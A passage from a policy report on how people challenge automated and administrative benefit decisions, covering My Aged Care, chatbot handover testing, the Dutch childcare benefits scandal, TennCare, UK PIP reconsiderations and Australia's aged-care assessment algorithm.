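Access to government-funded aged care in Australia similarly depends on a single service, My Aged Care, which the government runs through a website and a contact centre. Older people must get an assessment through the service before they can receive any of this care, and the result now comes partly from an algorithm. The Office of the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Review of My Aged Care* (2025) concluded that the service does not give all older people timely access to that assessment.

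Most of Missouri's callers failed to reach anybody. The Australian review found that the contact centre model is poorly suited to personal support, even when somebody answers. An older person with complex needs may have to explain their whole situation before either side knows what to ask for. The inspector-general recommended a larger and better trained workforce, more face-to-face help, and more help navigating the system. She also rejected the defence that the service works for most people, because those it fails have no other way into the system.

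Her office examined more than 1,100 documents from the health department and its contractors, received 36 submissions and visited the main contact centre in Wollongong. The submissions are few for a national service, and people with complaints are more likely to send them. They are also unlikely to include people who never found My Aged Care. The department's own papers are stronger evidence, and several of the findings agree with work the department had produced or paid for. The review is good evidence that the problems exist and have lasted since the service began in 2013, but it does not give the overall share of callers who fail.

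Australian law has given older people a right to equitable access to an assessment since November 2025. The service could answer most callers quickly and still deny that right to nearly everyone who is deaf, speaks little English or lives in a remote community.

### Chatbots and voice agents

Agencies increasingly use chatbots and phone voice agents to answer questions and decide who gets through to staff. These tools can help, for instance by answering a simple question at midnight. Harpool's 2025 order required more automation, including a menu option that would let callers request a paper application without waiting for a worker. The tools become dangerous when they leave people no working way to reach a human.

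Whether someone reaches a person depends on how the software recognises the request. A keypad menu accepts only the choices on its list. Many chatbots and voice agents score each message against a fixed set of purposes, such as "change of address" or "speak to an agent", and act on the one with the highest score. Someone who knows to type "agent" may get through at once. But if someone who wants a caseworker types "your letter has my income wrong and I need to sort it out", the software may class the message as "questions about letters" and send a general explanation of how to read one.

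Generative agents, which use a language model to write each reply, can handle requests worded in more ways. The agency usually tells the model when to hand over a conversation and gives it a function for making the transfer. The model may recognise a request for a human but offer to solve the problem first, or it may tell the person that someone will ring back without creating a task for staff. Even a correct transfer can end in a full queue or a closed office. Testers should therefore record separately whether the software recognised the request and whether the person reached a human.

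Missouri's chat illustrates the second problem. Davis tried twice to complete her interview through it, and each time it directed her to the call centre, where she could not get through. The department introduced an appointment scheduler in March 2023, and the chatbot can now use it to book phone or in-person appointments. This gives people another way to reach staff, but they still have to share a small number of slots with everyone else.

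Agencies and suppliers often judge these systems by the share of contacts that end without staff involvement, sometimes called the containment or self-service rate. A high share may mean that people got what they needed, but it may also mean that they gave up, believed a wrong answer or tried the phone instead. If the rate counts every chat that no employee joined, it would include both of Davis's chats.

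The agency could tell these outcomes apart by following up with people. Suppose 80 of 100 people end a chat without reaching staff. The agency finds from its records that 30 of the 80 phoned about the same problem within a week, and from interviews that another 15 gave up with the problem unsolved. The software then resolved at most 35 of the 100 contacts, not 80. Some of those 35 people may have accepted a wrong answer, so the agency should also check a sample of the answers against the case files.

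### Testing with trial contacts

Testers can measure most of this by trying to get through themselves, without waiting for the agency's figures. A test contact is a trial call, message or form that a tester sends to see whether it reaches a person who can act. Lawyers in Missouri did something close to this for clients. On 17 August 2023 one of them, Daniel Underwood, joined the interview queue in 150th place and waited 90 minutes before the phone system disconnected him. He tried again that afternoon and it turned him away. The next day he was 225th and gave up after 30 to 40 minutes. Three calls are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that knowing the system did not help him get through.

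Testers need to define success before the first call. One reasonable definition is reaching a person who can open the case and either change the decision or pass the challenge to someone who will decide it. Reaching an agent who only reads out the website does not count. Testers should also set a time limit, such as 60 minutes, and count any longer attempt as a failure, while still recording how it ended.

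Identity checks make test calls harder for outsiders, because staff will find no case on file for an invented caller. An agency can set up dummy records that look ordinary to its staff. An ombudsman or advice charity can work with real claimants who agree to take part and have a genuine question. Staff should not know which calls are tests, because they may handle those calls better than usual.

The result can depend on when testers call. A tester who rang Missouri's interview line only at 9 a.m. in early 2023 would have missed the afternoon refusals. Testers should spread their contacts randomly across opening hours and the weeks of a month, in proportion to when real people call. They should include weeks when the agency sends large batches of letters, because more people try to get through then.

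Suppose that testers make 100 contacts this way and 62 reach a person who can act. The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower, since another 100 contacts would give a slightly different result. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.62), n is the number of contacts (100) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 52% to 71%. The agency could fairly claim that more than half of such contacts succeed, but not that three-quarters do. Narrowing the margin to about five points either way would take roughly 360 contacts.

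An overall success rate of 62% can also hide a large gap between groups. If 50 of the 100 contacts were in English and 38 of those succeeded, the success rate would be 76% in English and only 48% (24 of 50) in other languages. The 95% interval for this 28-point gap is about 10 to 46 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, even with samples this small. Testers should set a minimum number of contacts for each group beforehand and publish each group's results separately.

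Tests of generative agents need more repetition because the agents can answer the same message differently each time. If an agent passes on a request for a human 80% of the time, five trials in a row will all succeed about one time in three, and a tester who stopped there could wrongly conclude that the agent always does so. Testers should write perhaps 20 versions of the same request and send each one five times, in a fresh conversation each time. Some versions should ask directly for a person, while others should describe the problem without words such as "appeal" or "agent", or include spelling mistakes, anger or two problems at once. Native speakers should write the versions in other languages, because a translation of tidy English will be tidier than what people type.

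Those 100 contacts provide less information than 100 separate wordings would, since an agent that misunderstands a sentence once is likely to misunderstand it again. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of contacts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of times each wording is repeated and r measures how alike the results for one wording are. With five repeats and an r of 0.2, the 100 contacts provide about as much information as 56 independent ones. A result of 62% would then have an interval of about 49% to 74%, and the agency could no longer be confident that even half of the contacts succeed. The agency also has to restart the test whenever it changes the model or the model's instructions, because the old results describe a different system.

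Disabled people should carry out the tests of disability access and be paid for it. An actor reading a script will not show how a voice agent handles a stammer, or how a chat window works with a screen reader, the software that reads a page aloud to blind users. The trials should cover text relay calls, slow or unclear speech, and people who need a question repeated. They should also include someone who asks for help understanding the forms, as Dallas did in writing. The department took his note as a request for a reasonable accommodation, according to Shepherd, but a year later posted him the renewal paperwork without offering help.

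## Having the challenge accepted and decided in time

Someone who gets through to the agency can file a challenge, but the agency may close it without checking whether the decision was wrong, or answer too late to help.

A person may miss the deadline for challenging a decision, which is one month for a UK disability benefit. The agency may demand proof and close the case if none arrives, or rule the challenge invalid. It may also require an internal review before the person can appeal to an outside body. Some people withdraw their challenge, and the rest wait in a queue for a decision.

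The harm caused by waiting for a review depends largely on what people have to live on in the meantime. A six-month wait mostly causes worry if payments continue. But if payments have stopped, or the agency is already collecting a debt, people can be evicted before they win their review, which means it wasn't available to them in practice.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a childcare allowance in advance and settles the final amount the following year. Parents must prove how many hours of care they used, what they were charged and that they paid it in full. In principle, those who have not paid in full can lose the whole allowance. Over several years the authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The authority also used a model to score applications for risk,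 but a specialist fraud team singled out the families described here.

*Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("no power play but fair play"), a report for the national ombudsman by van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder (2017), examines the case of about 232 families who used the same childminding agency. In July 2014 the authority decided to stop their allowances. Inspectors had visited the agency and 20 childminders and doubted the records, but they had not established that any particular family was ineligible.

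The law required the authority to ask for evidence, then send a reminder, then suspend payment if there was a concrete suspicion, and end the allowance only once it was clear that the family had no right to it. The authority ended the allowances first and asked for evidence afterwards. It said it had wanted to stop parents from creating evidence. The ombudsman answered that people could forge documents at any stage, so this was no reason to skip the earlier steps.

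On 9 July staff entered 1 September in the computer system as the end date. The first letter did not mention the right to object, which appeared only in the formal decision of 21 August, a day after the first missed payment. In October and November the authority told nearly all the families that they had no right to any allowance for 2014. It reclaimed the allowances for the first eight months of that year and, in many cases, those for 2012 or 2013.

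Parents who wanted support from September onwards had to apply again, but the system rejected applications for support starting on 1 September because the old entitlement ended that day. The authority said the system would have accepted a start date of 2 September, which the parents' lawyer disputed. The authority admitted that it had chosen not to tell parents about this option, and its staff had instructions not to promise callers anything.

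The parents filed 390 objections. The authority had 12 weeks to decide each one, or 18 with an extension. It missed the limit in 160 cases, or 41%, by an average of 18 months, and did not tell people about the delay. By late November 2016 it had decided 344 objections and found for the parents in 51% of them.

Most parents who objected to the claims for 2012 and 2013 did not have to repay while they waited, though they lived with uncertainty. Parents who objected to the 2014 stop had already lost their allowance. Care often cost hundreds of euros a month, and by the childminding agency's own count, about half its parents had left by November 2014. Others kept their children there and ran up debts. A parent who won in 2015 or later could no longer get the allowance for care after 1 September 2014. The Nationale ombudsman later wrote that some parents had given up their jobs or ended up in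 debt counselling.

Parents also had to argue without knowing what they had failed to prove. Many had taken every document on the authority's list to a tax office, and a counter clerk noted that one couple's papers looked right. In its decisions, the authority told parents only that their proof was insufficient, without naming the missing documents or months. One mother who asked what was missing kept receiving the general list. According to the lawyer, staff then refused objections because parents could not show that they had paid for care from September to December, even though the stop in payments had left them unable to pay. The childminding agency did not see the report on its own inspection until December 2016, two and a half years after the visit.

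The lawyer also accused the authority of withholding its notes of telephone calls from the courts. Internal documents from the Belastingdienst, the tax authority, show that officials proposed to respond in 2018 that an agency must send the court every document related to the case, but that the agency makes the first decision about which documents those are. One email describes a family who faced a claim of €55,850 and had lost both their objection and their first court case. The day before the hearing at the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, an official refused a request for the notes because the deadline for new documents had passed. The family's side produced the notes at the hearing, together with new proof of payment, and the authority later granted €38,526 plus interest. The official wrote that the notes had no bearing on entitlement and that the family could have supplied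 the proof earlier. That may be true, but the authority had never told parents which proof it lacked.

In March 2017 the Council of State ruled in another family's case that the authority had broken the rules on suspending payments, and that the family was entitled to the allowance for January to August 2014. A later ruling, reported by Nextens, a Dutch tax publication, found that the sudden stop had left a family unable to pay for care for the rest of the year. The ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the authority had violated its duties of fair play and promptness, and that slow decisions had helped make the stop permanent. The authority had changed its practice in mid-2016. According to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer (2017), the lower house of parliament, it now asks for evidence before ending an allowance, though it can still suspend payments.

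Two parliamentary inquiries looked beyond the tax authority. *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice") found in 2020 that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also found that administrative judges had upheld a harsh reading of the law for years, neglecting their duty to protect individuals. Parents who got past every delay could therefore still face a judge who applied that reading. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law") concluded in 2024 that parliament, government and the courts had all failed people, and warned that it could happen again.

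### Appeals closed without a hearing in Tennessee

The Dutch authority eventually decided most objections, but TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, closed thousands of appeals without a hearing. Under *Tenn. Comp. R. & Regs. 1200-13-19-.05*, the agency checks whether each appeal raises a "valid factual dispute". If it finds none, it asks the person for more information and dismisses the appeal unless they supply it within ten days.

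TennCare (2024) told a federal court that it had closed 5,767 appeals this way and had held 6,706 hearings on terminations and renewals. It argued that the plaintiffs had not identified anyone who was denied a hearing they were owed. The state's rule also lets the agency skip a hearing if the only issue is a law that requires an automatic change. This exception has some logic, since a hearing officer cannot change the law.

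After a five-day trial in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee held in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that the screen violated both the Medicaid Act and the constitutional right to due process. The court also found that programming errors and design defects had kept TennCare's eligibility software from consistently considering every category under which people could qualify. TennCare nevertheless told people in its letters that it had considered them all. People whose category the software had skipped would have had to point out the mistake despite that assurance, and the screen would probably have stopped many of them.

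TennCare also refused late appeals from people who said they had never received a notice, according to Avery and colleagues. The court held that this violated due process too. But the people suing did not prove that TennCare had failed to provide hearings within the required 90 days, or that it had broken the law by sending letters asking people to explain their appeals. The ruling seems to let agencies ask for reasons, as long as no one loses a hearing for answering poorly.

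### Compulsory reconsideration in the United Kingdom

Like HMRC, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) makes most people go through Mandatory Reconsideration before they can appeal to a tribunal. The DWP publishes detailed figures for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of disability. Case managers decide PIP claims, so the figures show how a compulsory first stage affects challenges but don't measure how software performs.

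DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) tracks decisions in England and Wales from January 2021 to December 2025 and counts challenges to them up to March 2026. Its reconsideration percentages leave out withdrawn requests.

| | First decisions on a claim | Reviews of existing awards |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Requests for reconsideration | 710,000 | 300,000 |
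| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Completed reconsiderations that led to an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals in which the DWP gave way before the hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Decisions the tribunal changed in the claimant's favour, as a share of those it heard | 65% | 80% |

About two-thirds of people stop after reconsideration, including some who got what they wanted. So far, at least about 50% of reconsiderations of first decisions have ended with no change and no appeal, as have at least about 35% for reviews of existing awards. These minimums assume that nobody who won a change went on to appeal. Some probably did appeal for more, which would make the true figures higher. People with recent decisions may still appeal, which would lower them.

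The wait for a reconsideration has become shorter. The median was 87 days in October 2025, according to a DWP answer in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), and 43 days for new claims in April 2026. At the standard daily living rate of £76.70 a week, a new claimant whom the DWP had wrongly refused would be about £950 short after 87 days and £470 short after 43, even if the DWP later paid the arrears.

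### Reviews on hold in Australia

Sometimes an agency stops deciding reviews because it doubts its own reading of the law. From about 2003 to December 2020, Services Australia, which pays the country's benefits, unlawfully divided people's earnings between payment fortnights. This practice, called income apportionment, could put earnings in the wrong fortnight and produce a wrong payment or a debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia and the Department of Social Services* reports that both bodies learned of the problem in October 2020 and that about 100,000 cases were potentially affected.

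In July 2021 Services Australia paused the internal reviews that the legal problem might affect and stopped raising new debts of this kind, according to the Department of Social Services. The Commonwealth Ombudsman learned in February 2023, about 19 months later, that the agencies had put roughly 13,000 requests for review on hold. AAP's *Ombudsman seeks action over welfare management* later gave a figure of about 20,000 debts and reported that people had waited years. The ombudsman's office had been looking into complaints about slow reviews since around March 2021, but Services Australia had not told it about the legal problem behind the delays.

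There was a reasonable case for a pause, because if staff had decided 13,000 reviews under an unlawful rule, they would have had to decide them again. But a pause protects people only if the agency also stops collecting the disputed debts and explains the delay. According to Austaxpolicy, the ombudsman found in a second investigation that the agencies should have made more progress, and recommended clearer communication and a full plan to put things right. The agencies accepted all eight recommendations.

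### Following challenges to their end

Success rates, like average telephone waits, usually leave out people who are still waiting or have dropped out. An agency can include them by tracking everyone who received an unfavourable decision in a given month, whether or not they challenged it, and recording what happened to each person until every case is closed.

The Belastingdienst (2018) produced such figures for the childminding agency's families when the ombudsman asked for them. It now counted 235 families, and it had resumed payments to 14 of them after checking their evidence. Of the other 221 families, 166 objected and 55 did not. By May 2018, 115 of the objectors had won all or part of their allowance, 27 had lost and 24 were still waiting for a final result. A review of old refusals led to five more awards.

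The success rate in these figures varies widely depending on who is included. Among the 142 objectors with a final result, 81% won at least something. Among all 221 families, the share was 54% after the five extra awards, and it would rise to 65% if every open case succeeded. The authority counted 77 families as having had no right to the allowance, but up to 55 of them had never objected. It refused to send those 55 the apology it gave the objectors, saying they had received the allowance wrongly. Many may have, but the lack of an objection does not prove it, as Michigan's unappealed fraud penalties showed.

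The agency should also report the share of the cohort still undecided after 30, 90 and 180 days. Suppose it decides 60 of 100 challenges within six months, half of them within 30 days. It could truthfully report a median of 30 days for decided cases, although 70 of the 100 people waited longer.

When a challenge is recorded as withdrawn or rejected, the record may not show why. About 220,000 reconsideration requests for PIP, or 7%, have been withdrawn or cancelled since 2013, and Australia's aged-care figures, discussed in the next section, also include withdrawn and invalid requests. The Dutch authority granted allowances to some parents whose objections it had ruled inadmissible, so someone whose challenge is invalid may still be entitled to the money.

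To test this, an agency can draw 200 challenges at random from those it closed without a decision. Two people read each file to find out whether the person got what they wanted, gave up, could not obtain a document or never received a letter, and they call the claimant if the file is unclear. A reviewer then decides each case as if the agency had accepted it. In a hypothetical sample where 30 of the 200 should have won, the rate would be 15%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 21%. For closures on Tennessee's scale, that would mean roughly 600 to 1,200 people with good appeals. TennCare could have measured the real rate this way.

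Testers compare the time to a decision with the time to harm. When people file, testers ask them what they will lose and when, such as the date the rent falls due, the day the medicine runs out, or the week the nursery gives the place away. A case passes if the decision comes before that date, or if payments continue until the decision is made. The Dutch process would have failed this test even without a backlog. The answer to an objection to the decision of 21 August 2014 was due by 13 November, and about half the parents left the childminding agency that autumn.

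An agency can meet this test by deciding faster or by continuing to pay. The Dutch authority estimated that about €2.4 million a year was at stake, so paying all 235 families for another 12 weeks would have cost about €550,000. It would have had to reclaim some of this, and some families might never have been able to repay. But at least 134 of them turned out to be entitled to some or all of the allowance.

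### Weak claims and exhausted claimants

Agencies can argue that these filters remove hopeless claims and leave reviewers more time for good ones. Reconsideration also corrects some errors without the cost of a tribunal. The evidence partly supports this defence. DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) draws on interviews with 37 claimants, 20 of whom had not asked for a reconsideration. Some of those 20 were content with their award or had never expected to qualify.

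Others were worn out, thought a challenge would change nothing or could not remember the letter mentioning one. One person who had scored no points was still waiting to see a specialist and so had little evidence to send. The claim looks weak on file but might become strong after the appointment. The interviews did not cover appeals, so they do not show why so many people stop after reconsideration. Independent interviewers should ask people who let the appeal deadline pass why they did so, and let them answer in their own words before offering a list of reasons.

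The tribunal's 65% success rate for first decisions might be high because people with weak claims gave up, or because the DWP makes many mistakes and only the most determined claimants get them corrected. The DWP conceded 45% of appeals against award reviews before the hearing, which is more informative because it had already reconsidered those decisions. New evidence may explain some of the changes, but reconsideration probably missed many errors that the DWP recognised once someone appealed.

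An experiment could test whether people give up after a failed reconsideration because their claims are weak or because they are exhausted. Researchers would offer a random half of 2,000 such people help with filing an appeal. Suppose that 340 of the 1,000 without the offer appeal and 200 win, while 440 of the 1,000 with the offer appeal and 255 win. The extra 100 appeals have then produced 55 extra wins, so many of the people who would otherwise have stopped had good claims. With only five extra wins, the agency could fairly say that requiring reconsideration first had mostly filtered out weak claims. The helpers should only get the form in on time, because if they also helped argue the case, people who would have appealed anyway would win more often too.

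## Whether the reviewer can change the result

Even when an agency accepts a challenge promptly, the reviewer may agree that the result is wrong but have no authority to change it. The people who assess older Australians for home care have lacked this authority since November 2025. They interview the person and enter the answers, but they must accept the funding level that the software produces.

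### Four powers

A reviewer may be able to correct an input and run the system again. If an agency has counted too few people in a household, the reviewer enters the right number and the software recalculates the income limit. This is enough when the rule is sound and a fact is wrong, but it doesn't help someone whose facts are all correct.

That person needs the reviewer to *override* the result. An override leaves the rule unchanged, so the next person with the same answers will get the same unsuitable result and have to ask for an override too.

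Someone with more authority, usually a judge, may be able to *set aside the rule* if it is unlawful. This can help everyone the rule affects, though it normally takes a lawsuit.

Many reviewers can only pass the case on. If a call handler refers a case to a caseworker, who refers it to a specialist team that can only correct inputs, none of them can change the result for someone whose inputs are correct. Agencies call all of this "review", so an outsider has to ask what the person with the most authority in the chain is allowed to do.

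To use their powers, reviewers also need the file, including the calculation, which Florida's software deleted when it moved people off full Medicaid. They need to know how the system reached the result, because otherwise they cannot tell which answer to check. They need time, and a Florida caseworker with about 600 cases a month has roughly 16 minutes for each. They also need enough independence to disagree with the agency without risking their job or their employer's contract.

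Managers have to accept that the software can be wrong, too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) grew out of a complaint by Mr D about how Australia's Department of Home Affairs had handled visas for him and his family. The ombudsman concluded more broadly that public service agencies must be willing to check automated decisions.

### How Australia's assessment tool sets a funding level

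Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) determines who can get continuing help at home, how much the government pays and how soon the help starts. About 1.1 million people receive aged care through the home support system, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

An assessor visits or phones the older person and records their health, abilities and circumstances. The assessor may also use one or more of 11 clinically validated tools, which are standard tests and questionnaires. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal documents that the department released under freedom-of-information law, describes what the algorithm then does with the answers:

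1. It works out what the person can and cannot do.
2. It considers how well the person's existing help meets those needs.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's care more complex than that of someone else with similar abilities and help.

The algorithm classifies the person as ineligible, places them in the Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or assigns them one of the eight funding levels of the Support at Home programme. A separate algorithm sets their priority for Support at Home, which determines how long they wait.

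The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the algorithm rules-based, which is true of the first two stages, whose conditions are in the Aged Care Rules 2025. The third stage uses regression equations, which give each factor a weight, and the Rules leave these out, according to an official's October 2025 email. Such weights normally come from data, and the department says it built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments. The tool is therefore partly a learned system, and a reviewer cannot check its last stage against a written condition.

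An assessment delegate, who holds the legal authority, approves each funding level under section 78 of the Aged Care Act. But the delegate has to apply the criteria in section 81-10 of the Rules, which the department reads as allowing only the continuing level set by the algorithm. Because a delegate approves each level, Health Minister Mark Butler could tell reporters that there was "substantial human involvement", as SBS News' *Never seen anything so complicated* reports, even though no human could choose a different level.

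A person's priority can matter more than their funding level. SBS News reports that John Wilson, aged 91, was assigned level 7, worth $58,000 a year, which was more than his family had expected. But the algorithm gave him a low priority, which meant a ten-month wait. His daughter, Lynne Meehan, wrote to the aged care minister in January 2026 that this was "quite possibly a lifetime" for a man his age. He died in late April, and the funding came through three weeks later. Correcting an input would have helped him only if one of the recorded answers was wrong.

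### How the department narrowed the override

The department first tested the assessment questions in a three-month trial that began in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments. It then hired Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to judge whether the data were good enough to build a funding system on. Taylor Fry reviewed the data, not the model. It expected that a human might still make the final funding decision, and it called this an important limitation on its opinion. Its remit did not cover whether the system would work well enough without that human. It also thought it would be prudent to run such a system for a time without using it to determine anyone's funding.

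Fewer than 3% of the people in the trial, or about 660, completed each of the scales for incontinence and depression, probably because few met the criteria for using them.

According to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, early guidance promised that assessors could override the algorithm. On 31 October 2025, the day before the new system began, the department issued a revised manual that limited the override to recommending residential care, transition care and short-term help such as end-of-life care. Assessors were not to use it to move someone between levels, such as from level 3 to level 4. Staff had also prepared to answer "no" if anyone asked whether assessors could override the algorithm for First Nations people.

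According to the released documents, the override function stayed in the software, although Liao and others have written that the department removed it before launch. The software would ask any assessor who used the function for a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. It promised a "supportive and educational approach", but those organisations hold five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion in total, so their managers had a good reason to stop assessors from overriding.

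The main obstacle was therefore the department's interpretation of the law, which reprogramming the software would not change. The department told assessment organisations that it had "clear legal guidance" and that the change would make outcomes consistent and equitable.

### Correct answers and wrong results

The department has blamed some wrong results on the answers that assessors enter. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the department had "missed the point", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Assessor error cannot explain a wrong result when the assessor recorded everything accurately, though assessors surely make mistakes, and better training would prevent some of them.

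Such cases are bound to occur, because even a validated test misjudges some people. Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* points out that these errors compound when a system combines several tests. Suppose an assessor uses five tests, each right for 95% of people, with independent errors. All five will be right for only about 77% of people. Many of the errors would be too small to change the funding level, so 23% is not an estimate of how often the IAT is wrong. Still, an assessor who sees that a test has misjudged someone cannot honestly correct the result by changing an answer.

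An assessor who can't override a result may be tempted to change it by overstating how much help a person needs. That might get one client the right funding, but it would leave a false record, and anyone who later used the data to improve the algorithm would be relying on invented answers. Susan Kurrle, president of the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine, told SBS News that some staff had resigned instead, because they believed results were wrong and could do nothing about them.

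### The review figures

Anyone who disagrees with their funding level has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. Liao reports that there have been 989 requests since the IAT became compulsory, and that the department had finalised 606 of them by early June 2026.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Department affirmed the decision | 92 | 15% |
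| Department varied the decision or set it aside | 132 | 22% |
| Person withdrew the request | 215 | 35% |
| Department found that the request had no legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

Only 224 requests, or 37% of those finalised, clearly reached a decision on the merits. The department changed the result in 59% of them. If the 65 missing requests also reached a decision on the merits, the share of results changed would be between 46% and 68%. Another 383 people were still waiting.

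This is a high rate of change, but most of the changes probably came from reviewers finding a wrong or missing answer rather than overriding the algorithm. A reviewer who reconsiders a funding level presumably has to apply the same section 81-10. SBS News describes the 132 as cases that "needed reassessing", which fits this explanation. If it is correct, the figures are some evidence about input errors among people who complained, but very little evidence about people whose answers were right and whose result was still wrong.

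SBS News gives the same totals but dates the 989 requests to March 2026. It also counts 178 requests in the whole of 2024-25, under the old system, while Liao counts 170. The dates don't affect the percentages. Over seven months, 989 requests average about 140 a month, compared with 14 or 15 a month under the old system. Worse results could explain the increase, but so could the publicity.

Butler called the number of changed decisions "vanishingly small", which is true as a share of all assessments. Assessors completed more than 200,000 in 2024-25, and at that pace 132 changes in seven months would be about one in 900. But most of the people assessed never asked for a review, so this share doesn't measure how many of them had a wrong result. Hal Swerissen, an emeritus professor of public health at La Trobe University, told SBS News that a "conservative" estimate would put the error rate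 within 1%. He had no measured rate to use because none was public. An error rate of exactly 1% would have meant about 1,200 wrong results in those seven months, roughly nine times as many as the department changed.

Reviews typically take 90 days, according to SBS News. Swerissen said that a person near the top of the scale who was placed one level too low would miss four hours of care a week. Over a 90-day review, that adds up to about 51 hours.

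### The Ombudsman's report and the government's reply

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating the tool in April 2026 after receiving complaints. Other bodies welcomed the investigation. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission asked for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. MND Australia (2026), a charity for people with motor neurone disease, warned that the investigation could miss the central issue if it looked only at complaints and not the algorithm.

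Anderson published his report on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions even when they judged a result clinically inappropriate. He also wrote that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework ...", Orange City Life reports. This makes the department's earlier assurance about "clear legal guidance" much less convincing.

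The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports that Anderson said many outcomes were inappropriate, but this cannot be a measured rate. The report is strong evidence about who may change a result, but it gives only weak evidence of how many need changing.

The department defended the tool by citing its 2023 trial and the more than 200,000 assessments from 2024-25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Taylor Fry's report supports him on the 2023 trial, since the firm had not examined any model and had left open whether a human would still make the final decision.

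Anderson also said the IAT was a "technological black box" unless the department explained more. The official who wrote the October 2025 email had said that it was "not a black box model" and that outside experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an expert can read a regression equation, but only after the department publishes it. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, shortly before Anderson's report. He welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use the information to reproduce a result. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations on automation from the royal commission into Robodebt.

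One of his ten recommendations was a new law that would let assessment delegates substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. Butler and the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said they would consider the report carefully. The government has also ordered an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, which should report in the first half of 2027.

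Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's output on clinical grounds. It would also require notices to explain how the tool contributed to the decision, and it would give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the algorithm was wrong. A Senate committee then recommended in an interim report that the government change the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, according to *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, HeadTopics' summary of an ABC story. The committee's members from Labor, the governing party, reserved their position until the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027. An online petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that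 the Senate has passed an override bill and that the government is blocking it. This claim needs checking against the parliamentary record, because a petition is a poor source for a bill's progress.

### The new routes and their limits

The government has added several ways to question a result since the tool began.

| Date | Route | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Correction | A delegate can ask for an error to be corrected within 42 days of the decision |
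| November 2025 | Reconsideration | The person can ask the department to review the funding level within 28 days of the notice |
| Announced 3 June 2026 | Motor neurone disease pathway | People with this disease get a separate route to priority |
| 29 June 2026 | Return to the assessor | The person can send the assessment back if it contains a clear input error |
| Announced July 2026 | Escalation of complex cases | Assessors can refer a doubtful result to the department and change the inputs, but the algorithm still sets the funding |
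| Expected January 2027 | Exceptional circumstances | The government will review some results more closely |

Most of these routes deal with wrong inputs. HelloCare criticised the June change for this reason in *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026), and noted that even the tool's designers had called some of its results wrong. The July escalation involves more people in the case but gives none of them the power to override the result. Anderson doubted it was enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in the Guardian. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which speaks for people in aged care, called it "a sensible approach" but told Liao that how to appeal was still unclear.

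The motor neurone disease pathway does help people whose answers are correct, but only those with that diagnosis. The government created it after the tool's results had repeatedly failed to reflect how urgently people with the disease needed care. Other illnesses also progress quickly. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) recounts a complaint to Anderson from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, and faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

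The government announced the exceptional circumstances route on 16 October 2026, ten days before Anderson's report. The route's value will depend on whether reviewers may change the algorithm's result when every answer is correct, and on how rare a case must be to count as exceptional. If reviewers can only check more thoroughly for input errors, the route won't help people like this woman.

### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

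Arkansas made a similar change almost ten years earlier. Its Medicaid programme pays for attendants who help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing and eating. State nurses used to assess each person and use their own judgement to set the hours of help. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups according to their assessment answers, with the hours for each group largely fixed. Nurses still did the assessments but could no longer set the hours, and many people's care fell sharply.

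Several of the people affected sued. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from applying the new method to the plaintiffs. The court agreed that losing care would do them irreparable harm, and that they would probably succeed in showing that the department had not properly notified the public about the algorithm when it adopted the rule.

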